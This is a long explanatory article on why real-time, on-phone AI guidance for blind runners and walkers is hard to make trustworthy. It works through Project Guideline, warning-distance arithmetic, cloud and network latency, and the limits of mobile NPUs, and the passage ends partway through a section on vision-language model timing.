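# Why AI that must act in real time on a phone, without the cloud, is hard to make trustworthy

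## What a phone must do to guide a moving person

In real-time phone guidance, a branch of assistive technology, a person carries a phone with its camera facing forward. Software uses the pictures to work out where the person is heading and what is in the way, then prompts them with sounds or spoken words while there is still time to act. Most of the research concerns blind and low-vision people. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (Zandi, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 108 studies of navigation aids for them and divides the history into four eras. The white cane and the guide dog came first and are still widely used. Ultrasonic, infrared and satellite devices followed, which could detect something 80 cm ahead but not tell whether it was a pedestrian or a pole. Neural networks made it possible to identify objects, at first by running on remote servers. Researchers have since moved the networks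 onto the device, because an answer from a server comes late and may not come at all in a basement or an underground station.

Guiding a runner is harder than guiding a walker because a runner has less time to correct a mistake. In 2019 Thomas Panek, a blind runner who heads the guide-dog organisation Guiding Eyes for the Blind, asked designers and engineers at a Google hackathon whether technology could let a blind person run without a guide. He recalls in *How Project Guideline gave me the freedom to run solo* that by the end of the day they had a rough demo in which a phone recognised a line of tape on the ground and gave him audio cues as he walked. A few months later he ran eight laps of an indoor track, his first unguided mile in decades. He later finished a 5K in Central Park with a phone at his waist, headphones, and a line on the road. Google called the work Project Guideline.

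### From camera to footstep

Every system of this kind follows the same steps. First, the camera takes a frame, a single still picture, typically 30 times a second. A runner moving at three metres a second (a 5K in just under 28 minutes) travels 10 cm between frames.

A model, meaning a neural network trained on many example pictures, then turns the frame into something simpler, such as a map of which pixels show the path. Ordinary program code compares this result with earlier ones, throws out flickers, estimates how far the runner has drifted, and chooses which signal to give, if any.

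The signal goes to the headphones as a sound or as speech. A beep takes a fraction of a second, but speech takes longer. One announcement from the walking app in *InSight* (Zheng, Wei and colleagues, 2026), "bicycle in two meters at eleven o'clock", takes about two seconds to say at an ordinary pace. The person then has to hear the signal, understand it and move. To allow for this, the model in *AI Guide Dog* (Jadhav, Cao and colleagues, 2025) predicts a walker's direction one second ahead, a figure that comes from studies of walking speeds and reaction times.

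Latency is the delay between an event in front of the camera and the system's output. It doesn't include the person's reaction time, which adds further delay. Errors in one step also carry into the next. If the model labels a shadow as the line, the code that computes the steering cue can work correctly and still direct the runner towards the shadow. A runner who follows that cue changes what the next frame shows, so the system's output also affects its later input.

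### What runs on the phone

Inference means running a trained model on new data, and on-device inference means doing this on the phone itself, without sending data to a server. Inference requires a very large number of multiplications and additions. Most of these can be done at the same time, but a phone's general-purpose processor (the CPU) is not especially good at that. Many phones therefore have an accelerator, a chip unit built for the arithmetic of neural networks. It is usually called a neural processing unit (NPU), though Google calls its own a Tensor Processing Unit. Hawkey (2023), in *Open sourcing Project Guideline*, reported that a model for estimating distances ran 28 times faster on a Pixel 8's accelerator than on its CPU.

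One of the two kinds of model that matter most for guidance is the segmentation model, which labels each pixel of an image, for example as path or not path. It does the same amount of arithmetic on every frame, so its running time is fairly predictable. It can only assign labels from a fixed list.

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. It can report that the path ahead is flooded even if nobody gave it a "flooded path" label. But producing the answer takes several steps. The model encodes the image as numbers, processes those together with the text of the request, then writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a longer reply takes longer. *How Far Are We From On-Device VLM Inference?* (2026) measures the three stages separately, which is useful because an accelerator does not speed them up equally. *Phase Matters* (Murthy, Mishra and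 Kotre, 2026) found that on a recent high-end phone chip, the NPU, a type of accelerator, encoded images 20 to 45 times faster than the CPU but wrote the reply, which is what a runner would be waiting for, only 1.18 times faster.

### How Project Guideline worked

*Project Guideline* (Yang, 2021) describes a system that guides a runner along a line painted or taped on the path. The runner wears a phone on a belt and harness, and bone conduction headphones that leave the ears open. The line makes the task much simpler, because the segmentation model only has to sort pixels into "guideline" and "not guideline". From the result, the app can estimate the runner's position relative to the line without location data.

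To save time, the engineers shrank each camera image from 1920 by 1080 pixels to 513 by 513 before the model processed it, cutting the pixel count nearly eightfold, and took the model's output as a coarse 65 by 65 grid. Smoothing and filtering code turned a series of these grids into a position. The app then sent stereo audio to guide the runner back to the line, or an alert to stop if the runner had veered too far.

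Getting suitable training data was harder than making the system fast enough. Public road images were taken from the roofs of cars driving between lane lines, and models trained on them did poorly when the camera was at the waist of someone running on a line. So team members taped bright lines onto paths, filmed themselves running at different hours and in different weather, and added tens of thousands of computer-generated images.

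Yang gives three requirements for performance. The system had to process at least 15 frames a second to give real-time feedback, run for at least three hours without draining the battery, and work with no internet connection, since a running path may have no coverage. On speed it passed comfortably:

| | Pixel 4 XL | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system, frames per second (15 required) | 29+ | 20+ |
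| Segmentation model alone, per frame | 6 ms | 12 ms |

The newer phone was slower. At 29 frames a second, each frame has about 34 milliseconds, and the model took only 6 of them.

A high frame rate can still come with high latency. A phone can produce 29 results a second that are each a good fraction of a second old, just as a car wash can release a car every minute while each car spends five minutes inside. A runner would care about the delay from camera to ear, but Yang published no figure for it.

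Yang also reported a "frame success rate" of 99.5%. If that means one frame in 200 fails, a phone processing 29 frames a second would get a bad frame about every seven seconds. A runner couldn't use a cue that jumped that often, so the filtering code matters about as much as the model.

The meaning of the sounds changed between versions. In Panek's account of the prototype, drifting left made the sound louder and more dissonant in the left ear, so the runner steered away from it. In the version that Hawkey describes, a runner who veers right may hear beeps in the left ear, where the line is, and steer towards them. Either convention can work, but a runner who had learned the first and switched to the second would turn the wrong way, even if every component worked as designed.

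The 2023 version did more than the original in other ways too. It combined many frames into a map of the line, so it could guide a runner who overshot a bend back to it, even when the line was out of view. It estimated distances to obstacles and sounded an alert for those in the runner's way. It also played a "stop" cue when the runner strayed too far, when it detected an anomaly, or when it could not produce a navigation signal.

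Even so, much of the safety came from outside the phone. The notes published with the code for Google Research's *Project Guideline* recommend a path at least ten feet wide, preferably with one-way traffic, so that the runner has five feet to drift on either side. They also call for a sighted spotter who stays close, and warn that the app "may function incorrectly or not at all". Google's *Running Guide agent*, a 2026 successor, works without the painted line, which was much of what made the original problem tractable.

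### The same chain at other speeds

Walking guidance involves the same steps, with more time for each. Jadhav and colleagues hung an iPhone 13 near the walker's chest and had the model choose between left, right and straight on. They chose a rate of two frames a second, which they judged sufficient for blind users, whose average walking speed they cite as 0.72 metres a second. A walker at that speed covers 36 cm between frames. Our runner, at three metres a second, would cover 1.5 metres, so a frame rate that suits walking can be too low for running. They based their judgement on walking speeds and the load on the phone, not on trials with blind walkers.

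Zheng and colleagues' app has an offline mode that detects objects on the phone at 33 frames a second, and an online mode that sends pictures to a server and gets about one frame back every three seconds. When 21 visually impaired people walked unfamiliar 300-metre routes, the online mode did best, with 86% of walks ending within five metres of the destination. The server could recognise more kinds of object and correct the phone's errors in position and heading. Every walker also had a white cane, which presumably detected the nearest obstacles, and an experimenter walked alongside for safety. Slower guidance can therefore work better than faster guidance if it draws on more information and something else protects the walker from nearby obstacles.

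Mobilio, an app from Harvard engineers, runs entirely on the phone and steers walkers with directional beeps, as Harvard SEAS describes in *A Smartphone Navigation App for People with Blindness and Low Vision*.

Sighted people may need warnings too. A phone on a dashboard that warns a driver about braking traffic goes through the same chain of steps, and so does one on a handlebar that warns a cyclist about an opening car door. The warning adds to the person's eyesight instead of replacing it, but at higher speeds the person travels farther during any delay. At 50 km/h, a car moves nearly 14 metres in a second.

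Describing a scene is a different job from guiding a moving person, even with the same camera and user, because a description of a shelf is still true two seconds later. Guided Vision, a feature of Google's Gemini Live assistant, describes surroundings aloud to blind users and tells them how to re-aim the camera (Keverenge, 2026, *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility*). Google warns people not to use the feature for navigation, safe movement or detecting obstacles, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Google запустила в Gemini Live функцію для голосового опису побаченого через камеру* (2026).

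### What "trustworthy" means for such a system

A system that steers a moving person deserves trust if it passes four tests.

1. The output is right. A system can fail here by a false alarm (a warning with no hazard), by a miss (a hazard with no warning), or by pointing the person the wrong way. Misses can be very common. The best model in *AI Guide Dog* caught 56% of left turns and 58% of right turns in its test footage, against 85% of straight-ahead movement.

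2. It comes in time. "Move left" may be correct for the frame that prompted it and wrong by the time the runner hears it. Zandi and colleagues argue that a walker is safer with a model that makes a few more mistakes and answers at once than with a more precise one whose answers arrive half a second late.

3. The system holds back when it does not know. Engineers call this abstention: giving no output because the evidence is too weak. It doesn't come for free, since a segmentation model will assign a label to every pixel of a frame full of glare. Someone has to decide how weak is too weak.

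4. Its failures are survivable. Phones overheat, headphones disconnect and apps crash. What counts is whether the runner can come to a safe stop when that happens, and a "stop" cue is no help if the part that failed is the one that plays it.

Someone must also be able to show that the phone does all four, with evidence that people outside the development team could check. Panek's 5K proved that a phone could guide a runner, but one runner on one prepared route is too little evidence to estimate how often the guidance would fail.

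On a phone, the tests conflict. A larger model usually gets more frames right but takes longer over each. Waiting for several frames to give the same result removes false cues but delays true ones. A system that stops giving instructions whenever the evidence is weak makes fewer mistakes, but it may also go quiet at the bend where the runner most needs it. Any backup for the main model has to share its battery and memory. Heat makes these problems worse. *An Affordable AI-Integrated Smart Cane for Multimodal Mobility Assistance* (2026) points out that continuous camera processing can quickly warm a phone and run down its battery. A system that passes in the first five minutes may therefore fail after fifty. A pass on one phone also doesn't carry over to the next, since Guideline's own segmentation model took twice as long on a Pixel 5 as on a Pixel 4 XL.

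## Working out how much time there is, and whether the cloud fits in it

A warning works only if the runner can finish reacting before reaching the hazard. The distance at which the camera must pick out a hazard therefore depends on the runner's speed, the phone's delay, the length of the cue and the time the runner takes to respond. Designers can use the same calculation to work out how long the phone can wait for a remote server.

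### The distance a warning needs

Suppose the runner has to stop. Until the runner begins to slow down, the distance covered is simply speed multiplied by the total delay. Slowing down takes more distance: at a constant deceleration *a*, a runner moving at speed *v* needs *v*²/2*a* to stop. Adding the two gives the warning distance:

*d* = *v* × (frame wait + inference + audio output + cue + reaction) + *v*² / 2*a*

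The frame wait is included because a hazard may appear just after the camera takes a picture. Inference here means the model plus the code that picks a signal. Audio output is the time the signal takes to get from the app to the ear.

Adding cue time to reaction time can easily count some of the same time twice. Ohn-Bar, Guerreiro and colleagues (2018), in *Variability in Reactions to Instructional Guidance during Smartphone-Based Assisted Navigation*, timed blind people walking with an app that spoke directions. On average, they began to turn 1.43 seconds after the start of a spoken turn instruction, so the figure already includes the time spent hearing a short instruction. The cue term should therefore cover only the time before the word the runner acts on. That is zero for a lone "stop", but several seconds for a sentence with "stop" at the end. The same walkers responded faster when a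 sound and a vibration told them that they had turned far enough, taking 0.87 seconds on average to finish turning.

*Audo-Sight* (Bradshaw, Riahi Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses 15 characters a second as a normal speaking rate. At that rate, the warning "There is a parked bicycle across the path ahead of you, stop" takes four seconds to say, and "stop" begins after 3.7 seconds.

Here are the values for a runner at 3.3 metres a second, which is a 5K in just over 25 minutes:

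| Term | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Frame wait | 0.07 s | 15 frames a second, Project Guideline's minimum |
| Inference | 0.05 s | Assumption; Guideline's model alone took 6 to 12 ms |
| Audio output | 0.10 s | Assumption; wireless headphones may take longer |
| Reaction to a sound | 0.87 s | Blind walkers, Ohn-Bar and colleagues |
| Reaction to speech | 1.43 s | Blind walkers, Ohn-Bar and colleagues |
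| Deceleration | 2 m/s² | Assumption; a stop in about 1.7 seconds |

And here is what they give for three cues that all mean "stop":

| Cue | Time before the runner starts to slow | Warning distance |
|---|---|---|
| A tick | 1.1 s | 6.3 m |
| The word "stop" | 1.7 s | 8.2 m |
| The twelve-word sentence | 5.4 s | 20.5 m |

Most of the distance comes from the speech and the person. The phone accounts for 0.22 seconds, or 73 cm. Bradshaw and colleagues note that some blind people listen to synthetic speech at more than 500 words a minute, and at that rate the sentence would need about 12.5 metres. It is unclear whether anyone can follow speech that fast while running beside traffic. The result also depends on the assumed braking rate, since a runner who can manage only 1 m/s² needs another 2.7 metres in every row.

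Stopping distance grows faster than speed, because speed multiplies the delay and is squared in the braking term. A blind walker at 0.72 metres a second, the average that Jadhav and colleagues cite, needs only 1.3 metres to respond to "stop", which is not much more than the reach of a white cane. Our runner moves about four and a half times as fast and needs six times the distance.

Rearranging the formula gives the time left for the machine. If the bicycle comes into view ten metres ahead, the runner covers 4.7 metres while reacting to "stop" and another 2.7 while braking. That leaves 2.6 metres, or 0.78 seconds, for the camera, the model and the audio. At fifteen metres, they have 2.3 seconds. At seven, even an instantaneous "stop" would come too late, though a tick might still work. Below about 5.6 metres, no cue in the table can stop the runner in time, wherever the computing happens.

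Most of the time, though, the runner needs steering, and then the sideways distance matters. A runner whose heading is off by ten degrees drifts towards the edge of the path at 57 cm a second. On the ten-foot path that Google recommended for Project Guideline, a runner who starts in the middle would leave the path after 2.7 seconds. With a tick, the runner drifts about 62 cm before responding. One more second of delay would increase the drift to 1.2 metres, and the edge is only 1.5 metres from the middle.

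### How much people differ

An average reaction time is a poor guide to any particular runner. Ohn-Bar and colleagues used more than 200 Bluetooth beacons to track 12 people who were blind or had very low vision along a 400-metre route through a public building, and logged 1,553 spoken instructions. Reaction time averaged 1.43 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.18 seconds. Someone one standard deviation slower than average would need 12 metres to respond to "stop" instead of 8. No improvement to the phone could make up for that difference, because the phone's whole delay in the worked example is less than a fifth of it.

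Age did not explain the spread, although 12 people are too few to rule it out. Judging from the video recordings, the spread seemed to come from differences in how people walked. Some anticipated the turn, which the app had announced in advance, and others slowed almost to a standstill. Turning too late or too early was the most common cause of navigation errors.

People also had more trouble with slight turns than with right-angled ones, because they struggled to judge how far to turn. At one diagonal turn in an open area, three of the walkers veered off the route several times. This matters for running because nearly every steering correction is a slight turn.

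These figures could be too short or too long for a runner, and only timing blind runners would settle which. The walkers knew a turn was coming, while a runner gets no notice of a bicycle across the path, so 1.43 seconds may be too short. But a trained runner listening for one familiar signal may respond faster.

One response is to fit the timing to the person. *Personalized Dynamics Models for Adaptive Assistive Navigation Systems* (Ohn-Bar, Kitani and Asakawa, 2018) describes software that starts with models of how earlier users moved. As a new user walks, it gives more weight to the models that predict that person well, and trains a new model alongside them. Its predictions of where walkers would be 20 seconds later were, on average, more accurate than a single retrained model's by nearly the width of a hallway. However, the instructions it chose were tested only on simulated walkers.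 Until a phone has learned its user's habits, the cautious choice is to plan for a slow reaction, which means detecting hazards 12 metres away.

### Answers about a world that has moved on

The usual test of a vision model is to give it a picture, wait as long as it takes, and compare the answer with that same picture. Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, pointed out that this overrates slow models, because the world has changed by the time the answer is ready. They proposed scoring the whole system continuously, by comparing its latest finished answer at every moment with the world as it is at that moment.

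Suppose a model needs 300 milliseconds to draw a box around an oncoming cyclist. If the cyclist is doing five metres a second and the runner 3.3, they approach each other at 8.3 metres a second, and the cyclist is 2.5 metres closer by the time the box is finished. The box would pass the ordinary test, but might well fail a streaming test, which compares it with where the cyclist is when the box is finished.

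With this scoring, the best model is usually somewhere between the most accurate and the fastest. Li, Wang and Ramanan also found that it helps to track objects from frame to frame and forecast where they will be when the model produces its answer. *AI Guide Dog* does a version of this by predicting a walker's direction one second ahead.

Forecasting can cancel out a delay only if the length of the delay is roughly predictable. If answers take 300 milliseconds every time, the software can forecast 300 milliseconds ahead. If they take anywhere from 300 milliseconds to two seconds, it has no reliable way to pick how far ahead to forecast. Forecasting also can't account for a pedestrian who stepped out after the camera took the picture. Both problems get worse when the picture has to travel to a server.

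### Putting the cloud into the sum

Using a server replaces the phone's 0.05 seconds of inference with a round trip. The phone sends the picture to the server, a model there processes it, and the server sends back the answer. How long that takes depends heavily on what the server does.

Hosted assistants that see and talk are the most tempting option because they can already describe almost anything. *A Modern System Recipe for Situated Embodied Human–Robot Conversation* (Lee, Gillet and colleagues, 2026) used two of them to hold conversations through a social robot with a camera. *A Low-Latency Interactive System for Real-Time Video Understanding Based on VLMs* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) connected an Android phone to a self-hosted server running vision-language models. Voice alone is no quicker, judging by *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone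 Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026), which played recorded lines to OpenAI's GPT-Live and timed how long a listener would wait for a proper reply.

| System | Delay | Distance at 3.3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Realtime (Lee and colleagues) | 690 ± 389 ms | 2.3 m; 3.6 m at one standard deviation above the mean |
| Gemini Live (Lee and colleagues) | 739 ± 593 ms | 2.4 m; 4.4 m at one standard deviation above the mean |
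| Own server, Android phone (Dai and colleagues) | 1,273 ms to first speech | 4.2 m |
| GPT-Live, voice only (Popoca Moran and colleagues) | Median 2,445 ms; 95th percentile 4,814 ms | 8.1 m; 15.9 m |

These figures somewhat overstate the cloud's delay for a guidance app, because they come from conversations. The wait includes working out that the other speaker has finished, which Lee and colleagues think accounts for part of the spread. A guidance app could avoid this step by sending pictures without anyone asking a question, but that wouldn't save enough time. In Dai and colleagues' system, the text of the question was ready 0.27 seconds after the user stopped talking, so skipping that stage would still leave about a second, or 3.3 metres. Popoca Moran and colleagues also ran GPT-Live with one-line instructions and no calls to other software, and its first sound still arrived 1.2 to 1.3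 seconds after the recorded line ended.

With ten metres' notice, the machine has 0.78 seconds to reply. An average OpenAI Realtime reply would arrive just in time if it began with the word "stop". A reply one standard deviation slower would be 0.3 seconds late. The runner would cover another metre in that time and reach the bicycle still moving at about two metres a second. With twenty metres' notice, nearly all the replies would arrive in time. The average delay therefore doesn't rule out the cloud, at least for hazards visible from far off, but slow replies and hazards that appear close by remain a problem.

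Lee and colleagues had a similar problem with their robot and kept the urgent part local. The hosted model controlled what the robot said and where it looked, while a small model running nearby tracked the person's face, taking 49 milliseconds a frame, because the robot had to adjust its gaze continuously. Looking away for half a second would only make the robot seem a little rude.

A server can also run a plain object detector, which is much quicker than an assistant that composes sentences. *Directives for Function Offloading in 5G Networks* (Dettinger, Weiß and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which a car sent images over 5G along an 8.8 km route through towns, woods and open country in southern Germany. For object detection, moving the data took a median of 150 to 310 milliseconds, depending on the server, and detection itself typically took another 150 to 250. According to the abstract,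 offloading suits only functions that can tolerate a round trip of more than 150 milliseconds. The paper's conclusion gives higher minimums of 200 milliseconds over the older LTE network and 300 over 5G, even if the server computed instantly. Our runner would cover 0.5 metres in 150 milliseconds, 0.7 in 200 and 1.0 in 300.

That would be acceptable for a runner ten metres from a hazard. But Dettinger and colleagues had good conditions. The operator reserved at least 100 megabits a second for them, the route had no tunnels, and the connection never dropped. Even so, some complete round trips for object detection took around three seconds, in which a runner covers 9.9 metres.

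Phones in everyday use meet worse conditions. In *Artic*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2026) recorded the upload speed of an iPhone 17 on a commercial 5G network as its user walked into a lift. They did this at 2:45 in the morning, when few other people were using the network, so that any change would come mainly from the building. Within 1.5 seconds the available bandwidth fell from 5 to 1.23 megabits a second. When they replayed this pattern to a video assistant, the sending software took about 1.2 seconds to detect the drop and reduce the video quality. Meanwhile frames piled up, and the delay reached 1,389 milliseconds, long enough for a runner to cover 4.6 metres. That delay is for the upload alone, before the server starts working on its answer.

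Runners go through underpasses and along the backs of large buildings, where the signal can fade as it does in a lift. A weak signal can delay the guidance and then, as video quality drops, make it wrong. Wu and colleagues found that blurred pictures led the model to wrong answers, and that a stronger model made the same mistakes when given the same pictures.

### Closer servers and faster networks

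Mobile networks keep improving, and operators can put servers near their masts (edge computing), so much of this problem might look temporary.

Nearby servers greatly reduce the typical delay. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TARMM*, built a small 5G network inside a university building, with a server on site. Most round trips took 15 to 40 milliseconds, even when the phone was moving. A runner covers 5 to 13 cm in that time, which is too little to justify rejecting the cloud.

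The slow cases are harder to remove. Moving the phone around the floor raised the 99th percentile, the delay that only one message in a hundred exceeds, from 40 to 124 milliseconds. A phone that sends ten frames a second would meet a delay that long about every ten seconds. A delay of 124 milliseconds would do little harm, because the runner covers only 41 cm in that time. The danger came during handovers, when the phone switches from one cell of the network to the next and data waits in a queue. In one test, a round trip during a handover took more than 1.5 seconds, long enough for the runner to cover five metres, and some messages never arrived. Frames sent around the same time tend to be delayed or lost together, so the phone can't fill the gap by comparing neighbouring frames.

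Yan and colleagues trained software to choose better moments for handovers, which cut the 95th-percentile delay by up to 44% compared with existing methods. Work like this will probably make long gaps rarer, but making them irrelevant would take a different kind of network, one that guarantees a maximum delay along the whole running route. Being closer to the server isn't enough either. In the German tests, the server in Frankfurt, 137 km away, got data sooner than the one in Mannheim, 75 km away, probably because it had a better connection to the network.

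A faster network would make little difference to the talking assistants. Popoca Moran and colleagues found that opening a connection to OpenAI's service took about 42 milliseconds for the round trip. Yet each reply took around 1,367 milliseconds in the network and the service, on top of the 0.8 seconds that the model took to begin answering, according to its own timestamps. OpenAI's published delay is also 0.8 seconds, about a third of what the listener waited. In Dai and colleagues' system, the video reached the server in 39 milliseconds, out of a total wait of 1,273. Most of the rest was spent preparing the images for the model, writing the reply and turning it into speech. A perfect network would save that system only the time a runner takes to cover about 13 cm.

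Wu and colleagues are more optimistic about what networks can do, but they reach much the same conclusion. They want an assistant to reply within 300 milliseconds so that conversation feels natural. A fast model needs at least 232 milliseconds even for audio alone, which leaves at most 68 for the network. Their improvements, which include keeping the video quality below what the connection could carry, cut the delay by 135 milliseconds, about the time a runner takes to cover 45 cm.

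### Sharing the work

A hybrid system uses a small nearby model for speed and a large cloud model for quality. Bradshaw and colleagues' Audo-Sight does this to answer blind people's questions about their surroundings. A classifier judges from the wording whether a question is urgent. An urgent question that none of the system's specialised tools can handle goes to both a small local model and GPT-5. The local model usually starts speaking first. When GPT-5's answer is complete, another model continues the speech from the point it has reached, adding details and correcting mistakes.

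For urgent questions, Audo-Sight's first words were ready about 80% sooner than with GPT-5 alone. Eight legally blind people tried both systems on still images, without knowing which was which. They preferred Audo-Sight's guidance in 62% of comparisons and GPT-5's in 15%, and said that a quick answer that is then corrected is better than a slow one that is more accurate from the start.

That preference is sensible for someone looking for a restaurant counter, but a runner may already have turned the wrong way when the correction arrives. The researchers found that the local and cloud answers contradicted each other in 27% of the pairs. If the first answer is "go left" and the second is "no, right", the runner will on average start turning left 1.43 seconds after the first instruction begins, having run 4.7 metres in that time.

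The urgency test doesn't work for running either, because it depends on the user to ask an urgent question, and a runner who hasn't noticed the bicycle won't ask about it. The study's "edge" device was a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, so the results don't show that a phone could supply the quick first answer.

A different hybrid would let the phone give every stop and steering cue by itself, and use the cloud only to add information that can wait. This avoids the late correction. But the phone must then guide safely even when the cloud is slow or missing, so the local model has to be good enough to detect hazards such as bicycles without the cloud's help.

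Local models aren't automatically faster than cloud models. In *OpenGlass*, Li and Yao (2026) connected a small camera on a pair of glasses to a laptop that ran a vision-language model, and compared it with two cloud models. With stored pictures, the cloud model Qwen-VL-Max began speaking after 984 milliseconds and a straightforward local version after 1,381, a difference in which a runner would cover about 1.3 metres.

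It lost once Li and Yao tuned the local version. They shrank the pictures, passed the text to the speech software as the model wrote it, and got the time down to 692 milliseconds. Shrinking the pictures made by far the most difference. With live pictures from the glasses over Wi-Fi, the gap grew:

| | Median delay | Distance at 3.3 m/s | 95th percentile | Distance at 3.3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
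| Tuned local model | 993 ms | 3.3 m | 1,780 ms | 5.9 m |
| Qwen-VL-Max in the cloud | 2,065 ms | 6.8 m | 7,293 ms | 24.1 m |

The second cloud model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, took nearly five seconds, but Li and Yao reached it through a VPN from China, so that time is a poor measure of cloud services in general.

Even the winning system is too slow for the bicycle at ten metres, because it needs 0.99 seconds and the budget is 0.78. A phone also has less computing power than that laptop. A small model that does a fixed job on every frame, such as the segmentation model in Project Guideline, saves time for a runner. Running it on the phone removes the network's worst delays. A large model that writes sentences would miss the deadline whether it ran on the phone or in the cloud.

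### What the phone loses without the cloud

The plainest drawback of running a model locally is lower accuracy. Li and Yao scored each answer from 0 to 2, with 2 for a correct answer the user could act on and 1 for a safe or partly correct one. The cloud models averaged 1.41 and 1.43, and the local ones averaged 1.28 to 1.33, excluding a slower variant that reasons before it answers. This small gap could be wider on a phone, because the local models ran on a laptop. The averages also obscure the worst result, which is that the tuned local model gave confident wrong answers 37.5% of the time on questions about reading signs. Li and Yao don't break down the cloud models' answers in the same way, so it's unclear how many of these errors a larger model would have avoided.

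The 27% of contradictory answers in Audo-Sight suggest a larger gap between a small model and GPT-5, but this figure also calls for some caution. Bradshaw and colleagues scored the small model using GPT-5's answers as the truth, so they measured agreement with GPT-5, which can be wrong too.

A phone working alone also lacks the wider knowledge that helped Zheng and colleagues' walkers in the online mode. A runner who relies on a small model for speed may get no warning of a hazard that isn't on the model's list. Doing all the computing on the phone also drains the battery and produces heat.

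The runner can get some of this back by asking the cloud only for answers that will still be true when they arrive. Before the run, a large model could check the route for roadworks or describe a junction, and a two-second delay would do no harm. At a standstill, the runner could ask the model what is blocking the path. A cyclist's position is out of date within a fraction of a second, so the phone has to calculate it locally.

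## Running the model on the phone's chips, and keeping it on time

A phone that detects hazards itself avoids network delays but still has other delays. With the bicycle ten metres away, the phone has 0.78 seconds to detect it and sound a warning. Waiting for a frame takes up to 0.07 seconds and getting the sound to the ear takes another 0.10, which leaves about 0.6 seconds for the model. Many models can finish in that time on a cool phone running nothing else, but doing so on every frame of a 25-minute run is harder because the phone heats up and other software competes for its chips.

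### Three processors and one memory

A phone's main chip has a GPU as well as a CPU and an NPU. The GPU draws the graphics, but it can also run a model because it does many similar calculations at once. The NPU has a matrix unit, which multiplies whole blocks of numbers in one step, and a slower vector unit for the rest of the work.

All three fetch their data from the same main memory. They also have a very small amount of faster memory close by. *Dynamic Flow, Static Graph* (2026) lists 2 to 8 megabytes for mobile devices. Even a small language model takes up several hundred megabytes, so the processor has to keep fetching the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from main memory.

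While the model reads the input (prefill), it processes all the tokens of the picture and the request together. One fetch of the weights serves hundreds of tokens, so speed depends on how fast the processor can do arithmetic. While the model writes the answer (decoding), it needs nearly all the weights again for every token, so speed depends on memory bandwidth, the amount of data the processor can fetch per second.

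A model's maximum writing speed is the bandwidth divided by the model's size. A model with 1.5 billion four-bit weights takes up 0.75 gigabytes. A processor that fetches 60 gigabytes a second can read the whole model 80 times a second, so it can write at most 80 tokens a second. For a model with 7.6 billion weights, the limit is 16. Cai, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?*, measured 54 and 13 tokens a second for models of these sizes on the CPU of a Xiaomi 15 phone.

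### Why the advertised speed predicts so little

Manufacturers advertise an NPU by its peak arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second (TOPS). Cai and colleagues measured that peak on the Xiaomi 15, along with the speeds that the 1.5-billion-weight model reached:

| | Peak arithmetic (TOPS) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Reading (tokens/s) | Writing (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | Under 0.4 | 57–60 | 329 | 54 |
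| GPU | 4.2 | 57–60 | 681 | 49 |
| NPU | 16.2 | 40 | 1,219 | 21 |

The NPU's peak arithmetic speed is more than 40 times the CPU's, but it read the input less than four times as fast as the CPU and wrote the answer at less than half the CPU's speed. Software that also rounds off the model's intermediate results raised the NPU's writing speed to 33 tokens a second, which is still slower than the CPU. Memory also falls short of its advertised speed. A Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 chip has a theoretical memory bandwidth of 68 gigabytes a second, but *Characterizing Mobile SoC for Accelerating Heterogeneous LLM Inference* (2025) found that any single processor on the chip got only 40 to 45 while writing the answer.

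Software can matter more than the chip. On a OnePlus 15, Cai and colleagues ran the same model on the same NPU with two programs. Qualcomm's program read 1,464 tokens a second, while the open-source llama.cpp read 115 because it used the NPU's vector unit but not its matrix unit. With two other models, llama.cpp's NPU code read memory out of bounds and the text predictions became useless, although the models worked normally on the CPU and GPU. A developer who checked the models' answers only on the CPU would have missed this.

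Even with good software, the matrix unit spends time waiting. *How Far Are We From On-Device VLM Inference?* traced the delay to attention, the step in which the model calculates how much each token should draw on the others. The matrix unit computes a score for each pair of tokens, and the vector unit then turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, a calculation called softmax. The matrix unit can't continue until it has those proportions. Softmax requires an exponential for every score, but the vector unit in Qualcomm's NPU has no instruction for exponentials, so it approximates each one with multiplications and additions. For an input of 1,024 tokens, one attention step took 2.76 milliseconds, of which softmax took 1.87 and the matrix multiplication 0.28.

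A cloud server can fill such gaps with other users' requests, but a phone usually has only one request to work on. Special hardware doesn't necessarily remove the gaps either. An NPU from another manufacturer, Rockchip, looks up exponentials in a built-in table, but softmax still took four times as long as the matrix work.

The best processor also varies by model. On the OnePlus 13T, Gemma4-E2B generated text more than twice as fast on the NPU as on the CPU, while SmolVLM2-500M was 50% faster on the CPU. A developer therefore has to time the actual model and software on each phone the app will support.

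### How long a short warning takes

The same October 2026 study provides enough data to estimate how long a vision-language model needs to produce a warning. It covers six models on three NPUs, only one in a phone and the other two on single-board computers. Averaged over all three NPUs, Qwen3.5-2B processed 729 input tokens a second and generated 16.7 output tokens a second, while NEO1.5-2B processed 254 and generated 11.4.

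The researchers timed tasks very different from guidance. In one, Qwen3.5-2B, running on the phone, navigated Wi-Fi settings from full-size screenshots. It took up to 37.4 seconds for a single turn and 146 seconds for all five. In the other, it summarised a 512-frame video and took 98 seconds to produce the first word. A guidance app would give the model one small picture and need only a few words back, so the token rates are more useful here than the task times.

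Suppose the request takes 40 tokens and the warning, "Stop, bicycle ahead", takes five. Both models turn a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 64 tokens, and one of 1,008 by 1,008 into 1,024. At the average rates, that gives:

| | Qwen3.5-2B | NEO1.5-2B |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop", small picture | 0.20 s | 0.50 s |
| Whole warning, small picture | 0.44 s | 0.85 s |
| "Stop", large picture | 1.5 s | 4.3 s |
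| Whole warning, large picture | 1.8 s | 4.6 s |

These times leave out encoding the picture. Murthy and colleagues timed four other models' encoders on a phone's NPU at 14 to 104 milliseconds.

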